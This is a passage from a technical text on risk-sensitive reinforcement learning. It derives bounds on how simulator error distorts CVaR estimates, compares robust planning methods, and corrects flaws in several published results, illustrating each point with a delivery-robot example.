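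In CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff, Bourigault and colleagues estimated the CVaR at 10% with 400 queries for each of 149 state-action pairs. The squared error of TIS was 76% lower than with complete runs that used the same number of transitions, 41% lower than with queries allocated by estimated visits, and only 18% lower than with queries allocated by their influence on the mean. The comparison with complete runs favors TIS because only TIS can start anywhere.

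TIS can do much worse than equal sampling. In an artificial problem where all pairs mattered equally, its squared error was more than four times that of equal sampling, because the pilot used up samples and the estimated influences were mostly noise. When one pair in ten decided the tail, its squared error was 16% to 22% of equal sampling's.

Bourigault and colleagues also applied the method to language models that review their own answers. In one set of tests, a model answers a multiple-choice question from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and further prompts then ask it to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer, depending on its stated confidence. Each combination of answer and confidence is a state that an evaluator can recreate by writing it into a prompt. The tests drew replies from fixed, recorded distributions, so the simulator was exact. With six calls per run, plain TIS was worse than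 equal sampling for two of the six models, with 1.38 and 1.77 times the squared error. The anchored version reduced the error to 6–9% of equal sampling's and had the lowest error of all methods for five of the six models.

Results were more mixed on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company reports. Anchored TIS beat complete runs at the larger budgets for Phi-4-mini, but complete runs and visit-based queries did better for Qwen3-4B. In longer reviews of six calls with Phi-4-mini, anchored TIS had 0.29 to 0.64 times the squared error of complete runs, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. The paper's abstract gives the range as 2.4 to 3.4.

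One of their theorems explains much of this pattern. If fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall short of the best possible return $x^*$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{E[Z]-(1-\alpha)x^*}{\alpha}$$

and the best queries for the tail are also the best queries for the mean. The delivery robot at $\alpha$ = 5% is such a case, and so were many of the FinQA questions, where severe errors were rare. An equally cautious method that used influence on the mean had a clearly lower error than anchored TIS in 15 of 16 FinQA comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, when the scoring made confident mistakes nearly worthless and bad runs were more common, anchored TIS won 23 of 24. Bourigault and colleagues suggest computing both sets of shares from the pilot and using the tail-based ones only if the two differ enough. That rule chose the better or an equally good method in 141 of 148 comparisons.

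## Proofs for a wrong simulator: how model error becomes error in risk

A wrong simulator's CVaR may be far from the real one, however many runs we use. Several theorems bound this gap, and the bound for CVaR is always the bound for the mean divided by $\alpha$.

### Two bounds on the error in CVaR

Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of returns. For the delivery robot, $d$ is 0.008, because the two distributions differ most in the probability of a crash, 1% against 0.2%.

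Suppose that returns lie in a range of width $B$, and take any cutoff $s$ in that range. The shortfall $(s-Z)^+$ is then between 0 and $B$, so its expected value can differ by at most $Bd$ between simulator and reality. The maximisation formula for CVaR divides the expected shortfall by $\alpha$. The two functions of $s$ inside the maximum are therefore never more than $Bd/\alpha$ apart, and neither are their maxima:

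$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{sim}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{real}}_\alpha\big|\le\frac{B\,d}{\alpha}$$

For the robot, the bound is 100 × 0.008/0.05 = 16 at the 5% level and 80 at the 1% level. The same argument without the division by $\alpha$ gives 0.8 for the mean. The robot's simulator makes exactly these errors, so nobody can improve the factor $1/\alpha$ without further assumptions. Below 1%, the bound keeps growing but the robot's actual error falls. The error is 60 at $\alpha$ = 0.5% and zero at 0.2%, because both tails then consist entirely of crashes.

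VaR has no bound of this kind. If the robot crashes in 1.01% of real runs and 0.99% of simulated ones, $d$ is only 0.0002, but the VaR at 1% is 0 in reality and 100 in the simulator. The CVaR at 1% differs by only 1 point between the two.

The second bound uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution of returns into the other. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that

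$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{sim}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{real}}_\alpha\big|\le\frac{W}{\alpha}$$

The proof uses the same steps. Moving a return by one point changes its shortfall by at most one point, so moving probability over an average distance $W$ changes the expected shortfall by at most $W$.

For returns in a bounded range, this bound is never worse than the first. Let $F(z)$ be the probability of a return of at most $z$. The Wasserstein distance equals the area between the real and simulated $F$, which is at most $B$ times the largest vertical gap between them. That gap is at most $d$, because "a return of at most $z$" is one event. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the intermediate version, based on the largest gap. For the robot, all three versions give the same value,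 because the two curves are 0.008 apart everywhere from 0 to 100.

The two bounds differ widely when the simulator is slightly wrong about every run. Suppose the simulator has the correct crash rate, 1%, but overestimates the battery cost and gives a safe delivery a return of 99 instead of 100. The total variation distance is 0.99, because the simulated return is wrong for every safe delivery, and the first bound is 1,980 at the 5% level, which is too large to be useful. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.99, but it gives a bound of 19.8, compared with a true error of 0.8.

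Even the better bound is 25 times too large here because it allows for all of the discrepancy to sit in the tail. A formula from Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, makes it easier to see which part matters. For returns between 0 and $B$ it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=B-\int_0^B\min\Big\{\frac{F(z)}{\alpha},\,1\Big\}\,dz$$

Wherever both the real and the simulated $F$ exceed $\alpha$, the integrand is 1 for both and the discrepancy has no effect. Between 99 and 100, the simulator's $F$ is 1 and the real one is 0.01, so the integrand is 1 for the simulator and 0.2 for the real system, which gives the difference of 0.8 above. But this calculation needs the real $F$ in the tail, which the engineer doesn't have.

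### From one step to a whole run

Simulators usually go wrong one step at a time, and the simulation lemma turns an error per step into an error per run. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulated probabilities of the next state are within total variation distance $\delta$ of the real ones. Picture a real and a simulated run of the same policy side by side, with their random draws coordinated so that they reach the same next state as often as possible. At each step they part with probability at most $\delta$. After $H$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$, so

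$$d\le 1-(1-\delta)^H\le H\delta$$

The error is then at most $BH\delta$ in the mean and $BH\delta/\alpha$ in CVaR.

With runs of 100 steps, returns between 0 and 100, and $\delta$ = 0.0001, the mean is off by at most 1 point. The CVaR at 5% may be off by as much as 20 points, and the bound for the CVaR at 1% is 100 points, the entire range. Reducing the bound for the CVaR at 5% to 1 point would require $\delta$ = 0.000005.

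An error this large can actually occur. If the real robot has a 0.0001 chance of crashing at each step and the simulated robot never crashes, the real robot crashes in 0.995% of runs. The CVaR at 5% is then 80.1 in reality and 100 in the simulator.

A finer version of the lemma replaces the worst $\delta$ by the errors that the policy actually encounters:

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{sim}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{real}}_\alpha\big|\le\frac{B}{\alpha}\,E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

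Here $\delta(s_t,a_t)$ is the error at the state and action of step $t$, and the expectation is over the states that the policy visits. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a family of risk measures, each a weighted average of quantiles. They measure transition error in the $L_1$ norm, which is twice the total variation distance, so their version gives 40 instead of 20 in the example above. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, prove a similar bound on the expected shortfall. Their bound holds whether one counts the visits in reality or in the simulator, although their statement uses one count and the recursion in their printed proof produces the other.

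The busy street from the first section illustrates the weighting. The real robot enters it in 10% of runs and crashes in 10% of those. If the simulator has the right entry rate but a crash rate of only 2% in the street, the error there is 0.08. The weighted error is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, and the bound is again 16 at the 5% level. With the unweighted lemma, which uses 0.08, the bound would be 160.

The weighted lemma can still be far too cautious. In the original version of the example, the simulator is right about the danger in the street but sends the robot there in only 2% of runs. The error of 0.08 occurs at the entrance, which every run passes, so the bound is 160, while the true error is 16. The lemma counts every misdirected run as losing the full 100 points, but a robot in the street has an expected shortfall of only 10, which gives 0.08 × 10/0.05 = 16. Computing this tighter figure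 requires knowing how much each wrong turn changes the expected shortfall.

Bastani and colleagues also include errors in the rewards, which they measure by the largest gap between the real and simulated distribution functions of each reward. This part of their lemma fails for policies that react to past rewards, although the lemma claims to cover them. Suppose the first reward is a random even number of hundredths in reality and a random odd number of hundredths in the simulator. The gap between the distribution functions is only 0.02. But a policy that takes an action worth 1 after an even number and an action worth 0 after an odd number would have a mean return almost 1 higher in reality than in the simulator. Using finer numbers can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the mean returns would still differ by almost 1. This matters because the best policy for static CVaR generally depends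 on the rewards so far. The objection doesn't affect the part of the lemma about transitions.

The lemma works badly for physics simulators. If a deterministic simulator puts the robot one millimetre from its real position, the simulated and real distributions over positions don't overlap, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is useless. The Wasserstein distance between them is only a millimetre, but later steps can magnify it. If each of 100 steps adds a millimetre of error and leaves the existing displacement unchanged, the total is 10 centimetres. If each step also stretches the existing displacement by 5%, the total is 2.6 metres. Even a millimetre can decide whether the robot clips the kerb, so a small distance between states doesn't guarantee a small distance between returns.

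Nested CVaR has the same overall limit on its error, $BH\delta/\alpha$. The errors of later steps add, because a change of at most $e$ in all later values changes their CVaR by at most $e$. But the weighting by ordinary visits no longer works, because nested CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad transition by $1/\alpha$ at every step. The simulator that understates the danger of the busy street gives a nested value of 60 at the 5% level, while the true value is 0. Its static CVaR is off by only 16.

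Optimising a policy in the simulator can double the error. If every policy's simulated risk is within $e$ of its true risk, the simulator can underestimate the risk of the policy that looks best by $e$ and overestimate the risk of the truly best one by $e$. The chosen policy's true risk can then be up to $2e$ higher than the best policy's, which is 40 points in the 100-step example.

### RA-UCB with a biased simulator

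The guarantee for RA-UCB, the risk-averse learning algorithm of Lam and colleagues, assumes that the weak simulator draws next states from the true distribution. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, drops that assumption. As before, there are $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1.

Let the simulator's law be off by up to $\delta$ for each state and action. Values are at most $H$, so even with unlimited samples a risk estimate can be wrong by $H\delta/\alpha$. The regret bound contains the term $2TH\cdot\Xi$, in which $\Xi$ stands for the error of the risk estimates. With the bias included it becomes

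$$2TH\Big(\Xi+\frac{H\delta}{\alpha}\Big)$$

More samples shrink $\Xi$ but not the bias, which contributes $2TH^2\delta/\alpha$, a term proportional to the number of episodes $T$. With the 30 steps and $\alpha$ = 10% of the slippery-room experiment, $\delta$ = 0.0001 would add 1.8 per episode on a scale from 0 to 30. The bias also widens the error margin of the regression step, so the exploration term grows linearly with $T$ too.

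The two-button counterexample showed that the published bound is false for some problems, so putting a bias into it proves little by itself. Two further arguments support the conclusion, and the first doesn't use the published proof. Nested values in the simulator and in reality differ by at most $H^2\delta/\alpha$, so a policy that is optimal in the simulator loses at most $2H^2\delta/\alpha$ per episode, which is the same term.

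This is only an upper bound on the loss, but the car park, which looks safer than the old route only in the simulator, shows that linear regret can occur. RA-UCB learns the rewards for arriving and crashing from real episodes, but it takes the probabilities from the simulator. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it settles on the car park once it knows the rewards and loses 40 points of CVaR per delivery, or 40,000 over a thousand deliveries. About 30 of those deliveries end in a crash, and RA-UCB observes every crash but never uses them to correct the crash rate.

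Learners that estimate the transition law from their real episodes don't have this problem. Bastani and colleagues analyse one for static CVaR whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many episodes lead to only ten times the regret. They tested it on a frozen lake with four paths, which have rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 1. The paths cross three, two, one and zero places where the agent slips with probability 10%, so they succeed with probability 73%, 81%, 90% and 100%. At $\alpha$ = 33% the best path is the one with a reward of 4, which has a CVaR of 1.70, and their algorithm converged within 40 episodes. A planner with a fixed simulator that put the slipping probability at 5% would prefer the path with a reward of 6. That path has a real CVaR of 1.07, so the planner's regret would grow by 0.62 every episode.

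Learning from real data helps only if the class of models being fitted contains the real one. Zhao and colleagues assume this when they fit their transition model, and the model-based results of the 2024 paper on general function approximation depend on the same assumption. If it fails, the model's error may stop shrinking before it reaches zero, and the linear term comes back.

### Models that match the mean

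The harm from a wrong transition depends on what follows it, so one might train a model to be accurate only where errors would change a policy's value. A model is proper value equivalent if it gives every policy the correct expected return from every state. Such a model can still be quite wrong about individual transitions. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021 that a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment, when the aim is to maximize expected return.

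*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows that this does not hold for risk. Its example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$, both with a mean return of zero. With a discount factor of one half, choosing $b$ forever produces a return uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, but the model predicts a return of exactly 0. The model gets every expected value right, but it gives $b$ a CVaR of 0 at the 5% level when the true value is −1.9, so a planner that uses the model has no reason to avoid $b$.

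They prove that this is a general limitation. The only risk measures for which a proper value equivalent model is always good enough are increasing functions of the mean. A second result concerns measures that ignore the best $\varepsilon$ fraction of outcomes. For each of them there is a problem in which planning with such a model loses at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

from every state, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. CVaR at 5% ignores the best 95% of outcomes, so the loss can reach 95% of the largest possible return. A small example shows how. One option pays 100 with probability 95% and otherwise nothing, and another pays 94 for certain. A model that replaces the gamble by a certain 95 has the right means, and a planner using it picks the gamble. The real CVaR at 5% is 0 for the gamble and 94 for the other option.

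For this reason Kastner and colleagues propose proper distribution equivalence, which requires the model to reproduce the distribution of returns for every policy. For any risk measure, a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in reality, because equal distributions have equal risk. But a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so a learning algorithm can store only an approximation.

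Their practical version requires the model to match a chosen list of statistics of the return $Z$, such as its first two moments (the averages of $Z$ and $Z^2$). Planning in the model is then optimal for any risk measure that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the listed statistics. For example, if the list includes the mean and the variance, planning in the model is optimal for the mean minus any multiple of the variance.

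The first set of experiments used the first two moments, but CVaR is not a weighted sum of them. In each of three small environments, Kastner and colleagues used a thousand random policies to fit 20 models that matched the mean and 20 that matched the first two moments. They then planned for CVaR at $\alpha$ = 50% in each model and measured the results in the true environment. The two-moment models gave better policies in all three environments. In the frozen-lake environment, planning with the mean-matched models gave a CVaR of 0.

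These results support the general idea, but the paper goes too far in presenting them as a demonstration of the theorem about weighted sums. They also say little about rare disasters. If a return has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its CVaR can lie anywhere between $\mu$ and

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha$ = 50% that leaves a range of one standard deviation, so a model with the right moments can't be very wrong. At 5% the range is 4.4 standard deviations, and at 1% it is almost 10.

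The second experiment used simulated option trading. Kastner and colleagues took an existing model-free algorithm and added either a mean-matched model or one that also matched other statistics of the return. They trained policies for ten values of $\alpha$, with only 10,000 interactions and ten repetitions for each. With the richer model, the algorithm beat the original at every $\alpha$ below about 80%. With the mean-matched model, it did poorly when $\alpha$ was small, although it had as much extra simulated data. This comparison is more informative than the first because it separates the benefit of having a model from the benefit of matching more than the mean.

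But the training loss for these larger problems can hide risk when the statistics are quantiles. The loss is the squared difference between the statistics of a next state sampled from the model and those of the next state that actually occurred. Its average is smallest when the model always predicts the same next state, the one whose statistics are closest on average to those of the real next states. This does no harm for moments if some state has the right average moments. For quantiles, suppose the next state leads to a return of 100 nine times in ten and to 0 otherwise. The average of each quantile is then 90, so the best single prediction is a state with a certain return of 90, even though the real CVaR at 5% is 0.

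### Extrapolating beyond the data

So far the tail has been something that the simulator at least produces. Often the question is about events rarer than any in the sample, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate to them. Its main tool is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For a wide class of distributions, the amount $y$ by which a bad run falls below a low threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

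$$P(u-Z>y\mid Z<u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scale, no longer the standard deviation, and $\xi$ determines the shape. If $\xi$ is negative, the losses have an upper limit. If $\xi$ is zero, losses become exponentially rarer as they grow, and if $\xi$ is positive, they follow a power law, with much larger extremes.

Suppose the robot's return includes repair costs, which have no fixed limit. Suppose also that 5% of runs fall below the threshold and $\sigma$ = 10. How far below the threshold is the worst run in 100,000?

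| Shape $\xi$ | Average below the threshold, worst 5% | Worst run in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 729 |

The three tails look similar at the 5% level but differ by a factor of more than eight further out. A sample of 1,000 runs has 50 below the threshold. If $\xi$ is 0.2, the standard error of the estimated $\xi$ is then about 0.17, so we can't reliably use the data to tell the three rows apart.

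The method also assumes that a disaster is a more extreme version of an ordinary bad run. This may be reasonable for repair costs or for the distance by which the robot misses a pedestrian, but not if ordinary bad runs are delays and the disaster is a battery fire. And a tail fitted to simulated runs estimates the simulator's tail, with all the errors of the simulator's transition law.

Distributionally robust methods deal with the last problem by looking for the worst tail among all distributions within some distance of the simulated one. The answer depends heavily on the choice of distance. Suppose the simulator gives a disaster the probability $q$. The largest real probability $p$ that the method allows for behaves as follows when $q$ is small:

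- With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of real over simulated probability, a limit of $\eta$ allows $p$ of roughly $\eta/\ln(1/q)$.
- With the Rényi divergence of order $a>1$, which penalises large ratios of real to simulated probability more heavily, $p$ is proportional to $q^{(a-1)/a}$. For order 2 that is the square root of $q$.
- With the Wasserstein distance, a limit of $r$ allows $p$ of about $q+r/x$, where $x$ is the distance in return between a normal run and the disaster.

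To compare them, choose each limit so that it just admits the real delivery robot, with its crash rate of 1% against a simulated 0.2%. Then apply the same three limits to simulators that crash less often:

| Crash rate in the simulator | Kullback-Leibler | Rényi, order 2 | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One in a million | 0.13% | 0.018% | 0.8% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

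The last row is the most important for rare disasters. Both divergences are infinite if something can happen in the real world that never happens in the simulator, so any finite limit on them excludes such a world. A method based on them can raise the probability of a disaster that the simulator produces, but can't account for one that it never produces. Importance weighting fails in the same situation for the same reason. The Wasserstein distance does allow for missing disasters, because it depends only on how far probability has to move.

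For unbounded losses, the Kullback-Leibler divergence has the opposite fault. If the simulated probability of a loss above $x$ falls like $x^{-k}$, the worst-case probability falls only like $1/\ln x$, which is slower than any power of $x$. Some admissible distributions then have an infinite average loss, so the worst-case CVaR is infinite at every level. With the Rényi divergence of order $a$, the worst-case probability still follows a power law, but with the smaller exponent $k(a-1)/a$. Order 2 halves the exponent, which doubles $\xi$. In the table of repair costs, raising $\xi$ from 0.2 to 0.4 at the same scale more than tripled the worst run in 100,000. Under the Wasserstein distance, the worst-case probability falls roughly like $1/x$ whenever $k$ is above 1, no matter how thin the simulated tail is.

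Simulated runs can't show which distance to use or how large to make the limit, because both describe how the simulator differs from the world. The same choice comes up when an agent plans against a set of plausible transition laws.

### Checking a simulator against real runs

Every bound above needs a value for the simulator's error, and the direct way to get it is to run the real robot. If the robot crashes in 1% of real runs, an engineer needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%. Until a crash occurs, the engineer has no reason to doubt a simulator in which the robot never crashes.

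Ruling out smaller errors takes more real runs. To put the CVaR at 5% within one point of 100, the engineer has to show that the crash rate is at most 0.05%, which takes 5,990 real runs without a crash for 95% confidence. The same precision at the 1% level takes about 30,000. Comparing entire return distributions, with no assumption about their shape, also takes many runs. The standard confidence band for a distribution function, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, needs about 28,800 real runs to narrow to 0.008 on either side, the size of the gap between the robot and its simulator.

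Checking individual steps does not always reduce the amount of real testing needed. In the example with a 0.0001 chance of crashing at each step, the engineer needs about 30,000 real steps for a 95% chance of seeing a crash, and at 100 steps per run that is 300 runs again. Checking steps reduces testing when the danger is concentrated in a place where trials can start. A robot that begins each trial in the busy street crashes in one trial in ten, so 29 trials are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. To plan that test, the engineer must already know that the crashes happen in the street.

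## Proofs for policies planned against a set of plausible models

An engineer who can't do thousands of real runs can still ask how bad a policy would be under the worst simulator error that seems plausible. Computing CVaR answers one version of this question, because CVaR equals a worst case over altered versions of the simulator.

### The dual form of CVaR

Give each outcome a weight $\xi$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$, choose the weights so that they average 1, and take the weighted mean of the returns. The lowest mean that any such weights can produce is the CVaR:

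$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\Big\{E[\xi Z]\;:\;0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\;E[\xi]=1\Big\}$$

This is the dual form, and it follows from the maximisation formula. For any permitted weights and any cutoff $s$,

$$E[\xi Z]=s-E[\xi(s-Z)]\ \ge\ s-E[\xi(s-Z)^+]\ \ge\ s-\frac{1}{\alpha}E[(s-Z)^+]$$

The first inequality holds because $(s-Z)^+$ is never smaller than $s-Z$, and the second because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. The right-hand side equals the CVaR at the $s$ that maximizes it, so no weighting gives a mean below the CVaR. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$ fraction and zero on the rest gives exactly the CVaR.

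Each choice of weights describes a possible world in which an outcome is $\xi$ times as likely as in the simulator. At the 5% level, the largest weight is 20. Giving that weight to the worst 5% of outcomes raises the delivery robot's simulated crash rate from 0.2% to 4%, and the mean return in that world is 96, which is the simulated CVaR.

A simulated CVaR at level $\alpha$ is therefore a lower bound on the real mean return if no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The robot crashes five times as often in reality as in the simulator, and its simulated CVaR at 20% is 99, which equals its real mean return.

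### Shifting the level

A similar argument gives a limit on the real tail. Suppose that no real outcome is more than $k$ times as likely as in the simulator. Real CVaR at level $b$ is a minimum over weights of up to $1/b$ on the real outcomes. The real distribution is itself the simulated one with weights of up to $k$, so together these make weights of up to $k/b$ on the simulated outcomes. CVaR at level $b/k$ is the minimum over all weights of that size, and so

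$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{real}}_{b}\ \ge\ \mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{sim}}_{b/k}$$

For the robot, $k$ = 5, so its real CVaR at 5% is at least its simulated CVaR at 1%, which is 80. In this case the two are equal.

The condition on single outcomes is stricter than necessary. It is enough that, for every $z$, a return of at most $z$ is no more than $k$ times as likely in reality as in the simulator. This follows from the formula for CVaR as an integral of $\min\{F/\alpha,1\}$, because $F^{\text{real}}\le kF^{\text{sim}}$ makes $F^{\text{real}}/b$ at most $F^{\text{sim}}/(b/k)$. For example, the simulator that gets the crash rate right but overestimates the battery cost never produces a return of 100, so the ratio for that outcome is infinite, but the weaker condition holds with $k=1$.

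The extra caution also requires more simulation, because estimating the robot's CVaR at 1% as precisely as its CVaR at 5% takes 25 times as many runs.

The bound has two serious limits. The first is that ratios multiply along a run. If every transition can be up to 1.05 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, a run of 100 steps can be up to $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, times as likely. To bound real CVaR at 5%, the engineer needs simulated CVaR at 0.04%, where the tail consists entirely of crashes and the bound is 0. Keeping $k$ at 5 over 100 steps requires a ratio of at most 1.016 per step. But the factor of 131 applies only to a run in which the simulator understated the probability of every step. If a crash is a single event that can happen at any step, and the simulator makes it 5% too rare at each one, no run that ends in a crash is more than 1.05 times as likely in reality.

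The other limit is that no $k$ covers an event to which the simulator gives probability zero. The car park, where the robot crashes in reality but never in the simulator, has a simulated CVaR of 100 at every level. A more cautious level makes this wrong choice look better, because the car park's lead over the old route grows from 4 points at the 5% level to 20 points at the 1% level.

An engineer can allow for missing events by assuming that the simulator leaves out at most some probability $\varepsilon$ of the worst outcome. If the engineer sets $\varepsilon$ to the car park's real crash rate of 3%, the worst 5% of runs there are made up of crashes (3% of all runs) and safe deliveries (2%), and their average is the true 40. But the engineer has to get the 3% from a source other than the simulator.

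### Robust Markov decision processes

So far the policy has been fixed. A robust Markov decision process is the planning version of the problem. It replaces the single transition law by an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and the aim is the policy with the best worst-case mean:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ E_P^\pi[Z]$$

It helps to picture an adversary who picks the law from the set after seeing the policy. Most of the theory assumes that the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that doesn't depend on the choices elsewhere. Planning can then go one step at a time:

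$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big\}$$

The reason for the assumption is computational. Without it, the worst law in one state depends on the adversary's choices in all the others. Even evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard (Ni and Lai, 2024, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*), so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

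Rectangular sets often contain worlds that nobody believes in. Suppose a burst pipe has iced one of the ten streets on the robot's route, and nobody knows which. The robot has a 1.8% chance of crashing on the icy street and a 0.2% chance on each of the others. Whichever street is icy, the robot crashes in 3.6% of runs. But a rectangular set that lets each street be icy also lets all ten be icy at once, and then the robot crashes in 16.6% of runs.

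Nested risk is a special case. When the dual form is applied at every step, nested CVaR equals the worst mean return an adversary can cause by multiplying transition probabilities by up to $1/\alpha$ at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) credits this equivalence to Osogami. It explains why the delivery robot's nested CVaR is 0 in the busy-street example. Multiplying the 10% chance of entering the street by ten makes entry certain, and multiplying the 10% chance of crashing there by ten makes a crash certain. Together, these changes multiply the probability of a crash by 100, whereas static CVaR at 5% allows a factor of only 20 for the whole run.

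### A budget for the whole run

Chow and colleagues proposed an adversary that can multiply the transition probabilities at each step, as long as the product of its multipliers along any run does not exceed $\eta$. With $\eta$ = 20, it can double the probability of a bad transition four times, which leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the rest of the run. By their Proposition 1, the worst mean return against this adversary equals static CVaR at level $1/\eta$. An agent that maximises static CVaR at this level in its simulator therefore also maximises its worst mean return over all simulator errors within the limit.

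The proposition needs a small correction. Its adversary chooses multipliers that depend only on the time and the current transition, but the proof lets it put any weights on whole runs, which requires memory. Suppose that a robot makes two deliveries with a stop at the charging dock between them, and that each succeeds half the time and is worth 1. Its CVaR at 75% is 0.67. To push the mean that low with a budget of 4/3, the adversary has to make the second delivery fail for certain if the first succeeded and leave its odds unchanged otherwise. An adversary without memory can't distinguish these cases at the dock, and the lowest mean it can reach is 0.83. The error doesn't make CVaR unsafe, because CVaR is still a lower bound on the mean that the memoryless adversary can reach.

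*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turns the game into a training method in which an agent and an adversary with a budget of $1/\alpha$ learn against each other. The adversary observes its remaining budget, which is all the memory it needs against a policy that depends only on the current state. The method requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the adversary can read and change. The adversary can only shift probability among next states that the simulator could already reach, so it would never find the reversing cars in the car park.

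Chow and colleagues also tested robustness directly. They planned paths across a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half. In 400 runs over 20 altered maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and a policy planned for CVaR at 11% failed 5 times. On its successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only 4% higher. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because an obstacle in a previously empty cell causes crashes that had probability zero in the original map, and no budget covers those. More likely, the CVaR policy stayed away from obstacles because random slips could push it into them, and the same distance helped when the obstacles moved.

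### An error in planning for static CVaR

To find the policy, Chow and colleagues treat the current risk level as part of the state. The level starts at $\alpha$, and the adversary's multiplier scales it at each step. At every state, the algorithm picks the best action for the current level. They claimed that this method finds the optimal policy for all levels at once, and many later papers built on it.

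*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted the claim with an example that needs only one decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with 40% probability and 100 with 60% probability. In the second, it gets 10. The risk level is 50%.

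If the agent declines the gamble, the worst half of its runs all return 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so its CVaR is −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the algorithm gives 4.

This happens because the algorithm reverses the order of play, letting the agent choose its action after the adversary has divided the probability between the two states. The adversary's best division gives the first state 60%. Declining is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The gamble is also worth 4, because its CVaR at the resulting risk level of 60% is 0. With any other division, one of the two actions would be worth more than 4. A real policy has to commit first, and the adversary then has a better reply to each action. Since the two actions tie at the 60% risk level, the algorithm may return the gamble,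 whose true CVaR is −14.

The error can make a policy look safer than it is, even with a perfect model and unlimited computation. Hau and colleagues showed that the decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy that doesn't react to the tracked level. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that, for policies that do react to it, the computed value is never below the true CVaR and can be above it. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting level, and recommended training a separate policy for each level of interest.

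A sound alternative starts from the maximisation formula. For a fixed cutoff $s$, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall below $s$, which is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes the rewards collected so far. The planner solves it for many values of $s$ and keeps the best result. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect such methods. However, accumulated reward can range much more widely than a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the planner has more states to cover.

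### CVaR over an ambiguity set

Planning against budgeted errors protects the mean, but protecting the real tail requires planning for the worst CVaR over the ambiguity set, a problem Ni and Lai study. Their first set allows each transition probability to be up to $K$ times its nominal value. For this set, they conclude that planning for the worst CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the same as planning for ordinary CVaR at level $\alpha/K$.

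This is the level shift again, but it uses a ratio per step, while the bound requires a ratio for the whole run, so the result is too optimistic for runs with more than one random step. For example, if the robot enters the busy street in 10% of runs under the nominal model and crashes in 10% of those, and $K$ = 2, the worst law in the set doubles both probabilities. The robot then crashes in 4% of runs, and its CVaR at 5% is 20. Ni and Lai's rule uses the nominal CVaR at 2.5%, which is 60. The correct shift for two steps divides the level by $K^2$, which gives the nominal CVaR at 1.25%, or 20. The paper uses an infinite horizon, for which no finite shift is safe in general.

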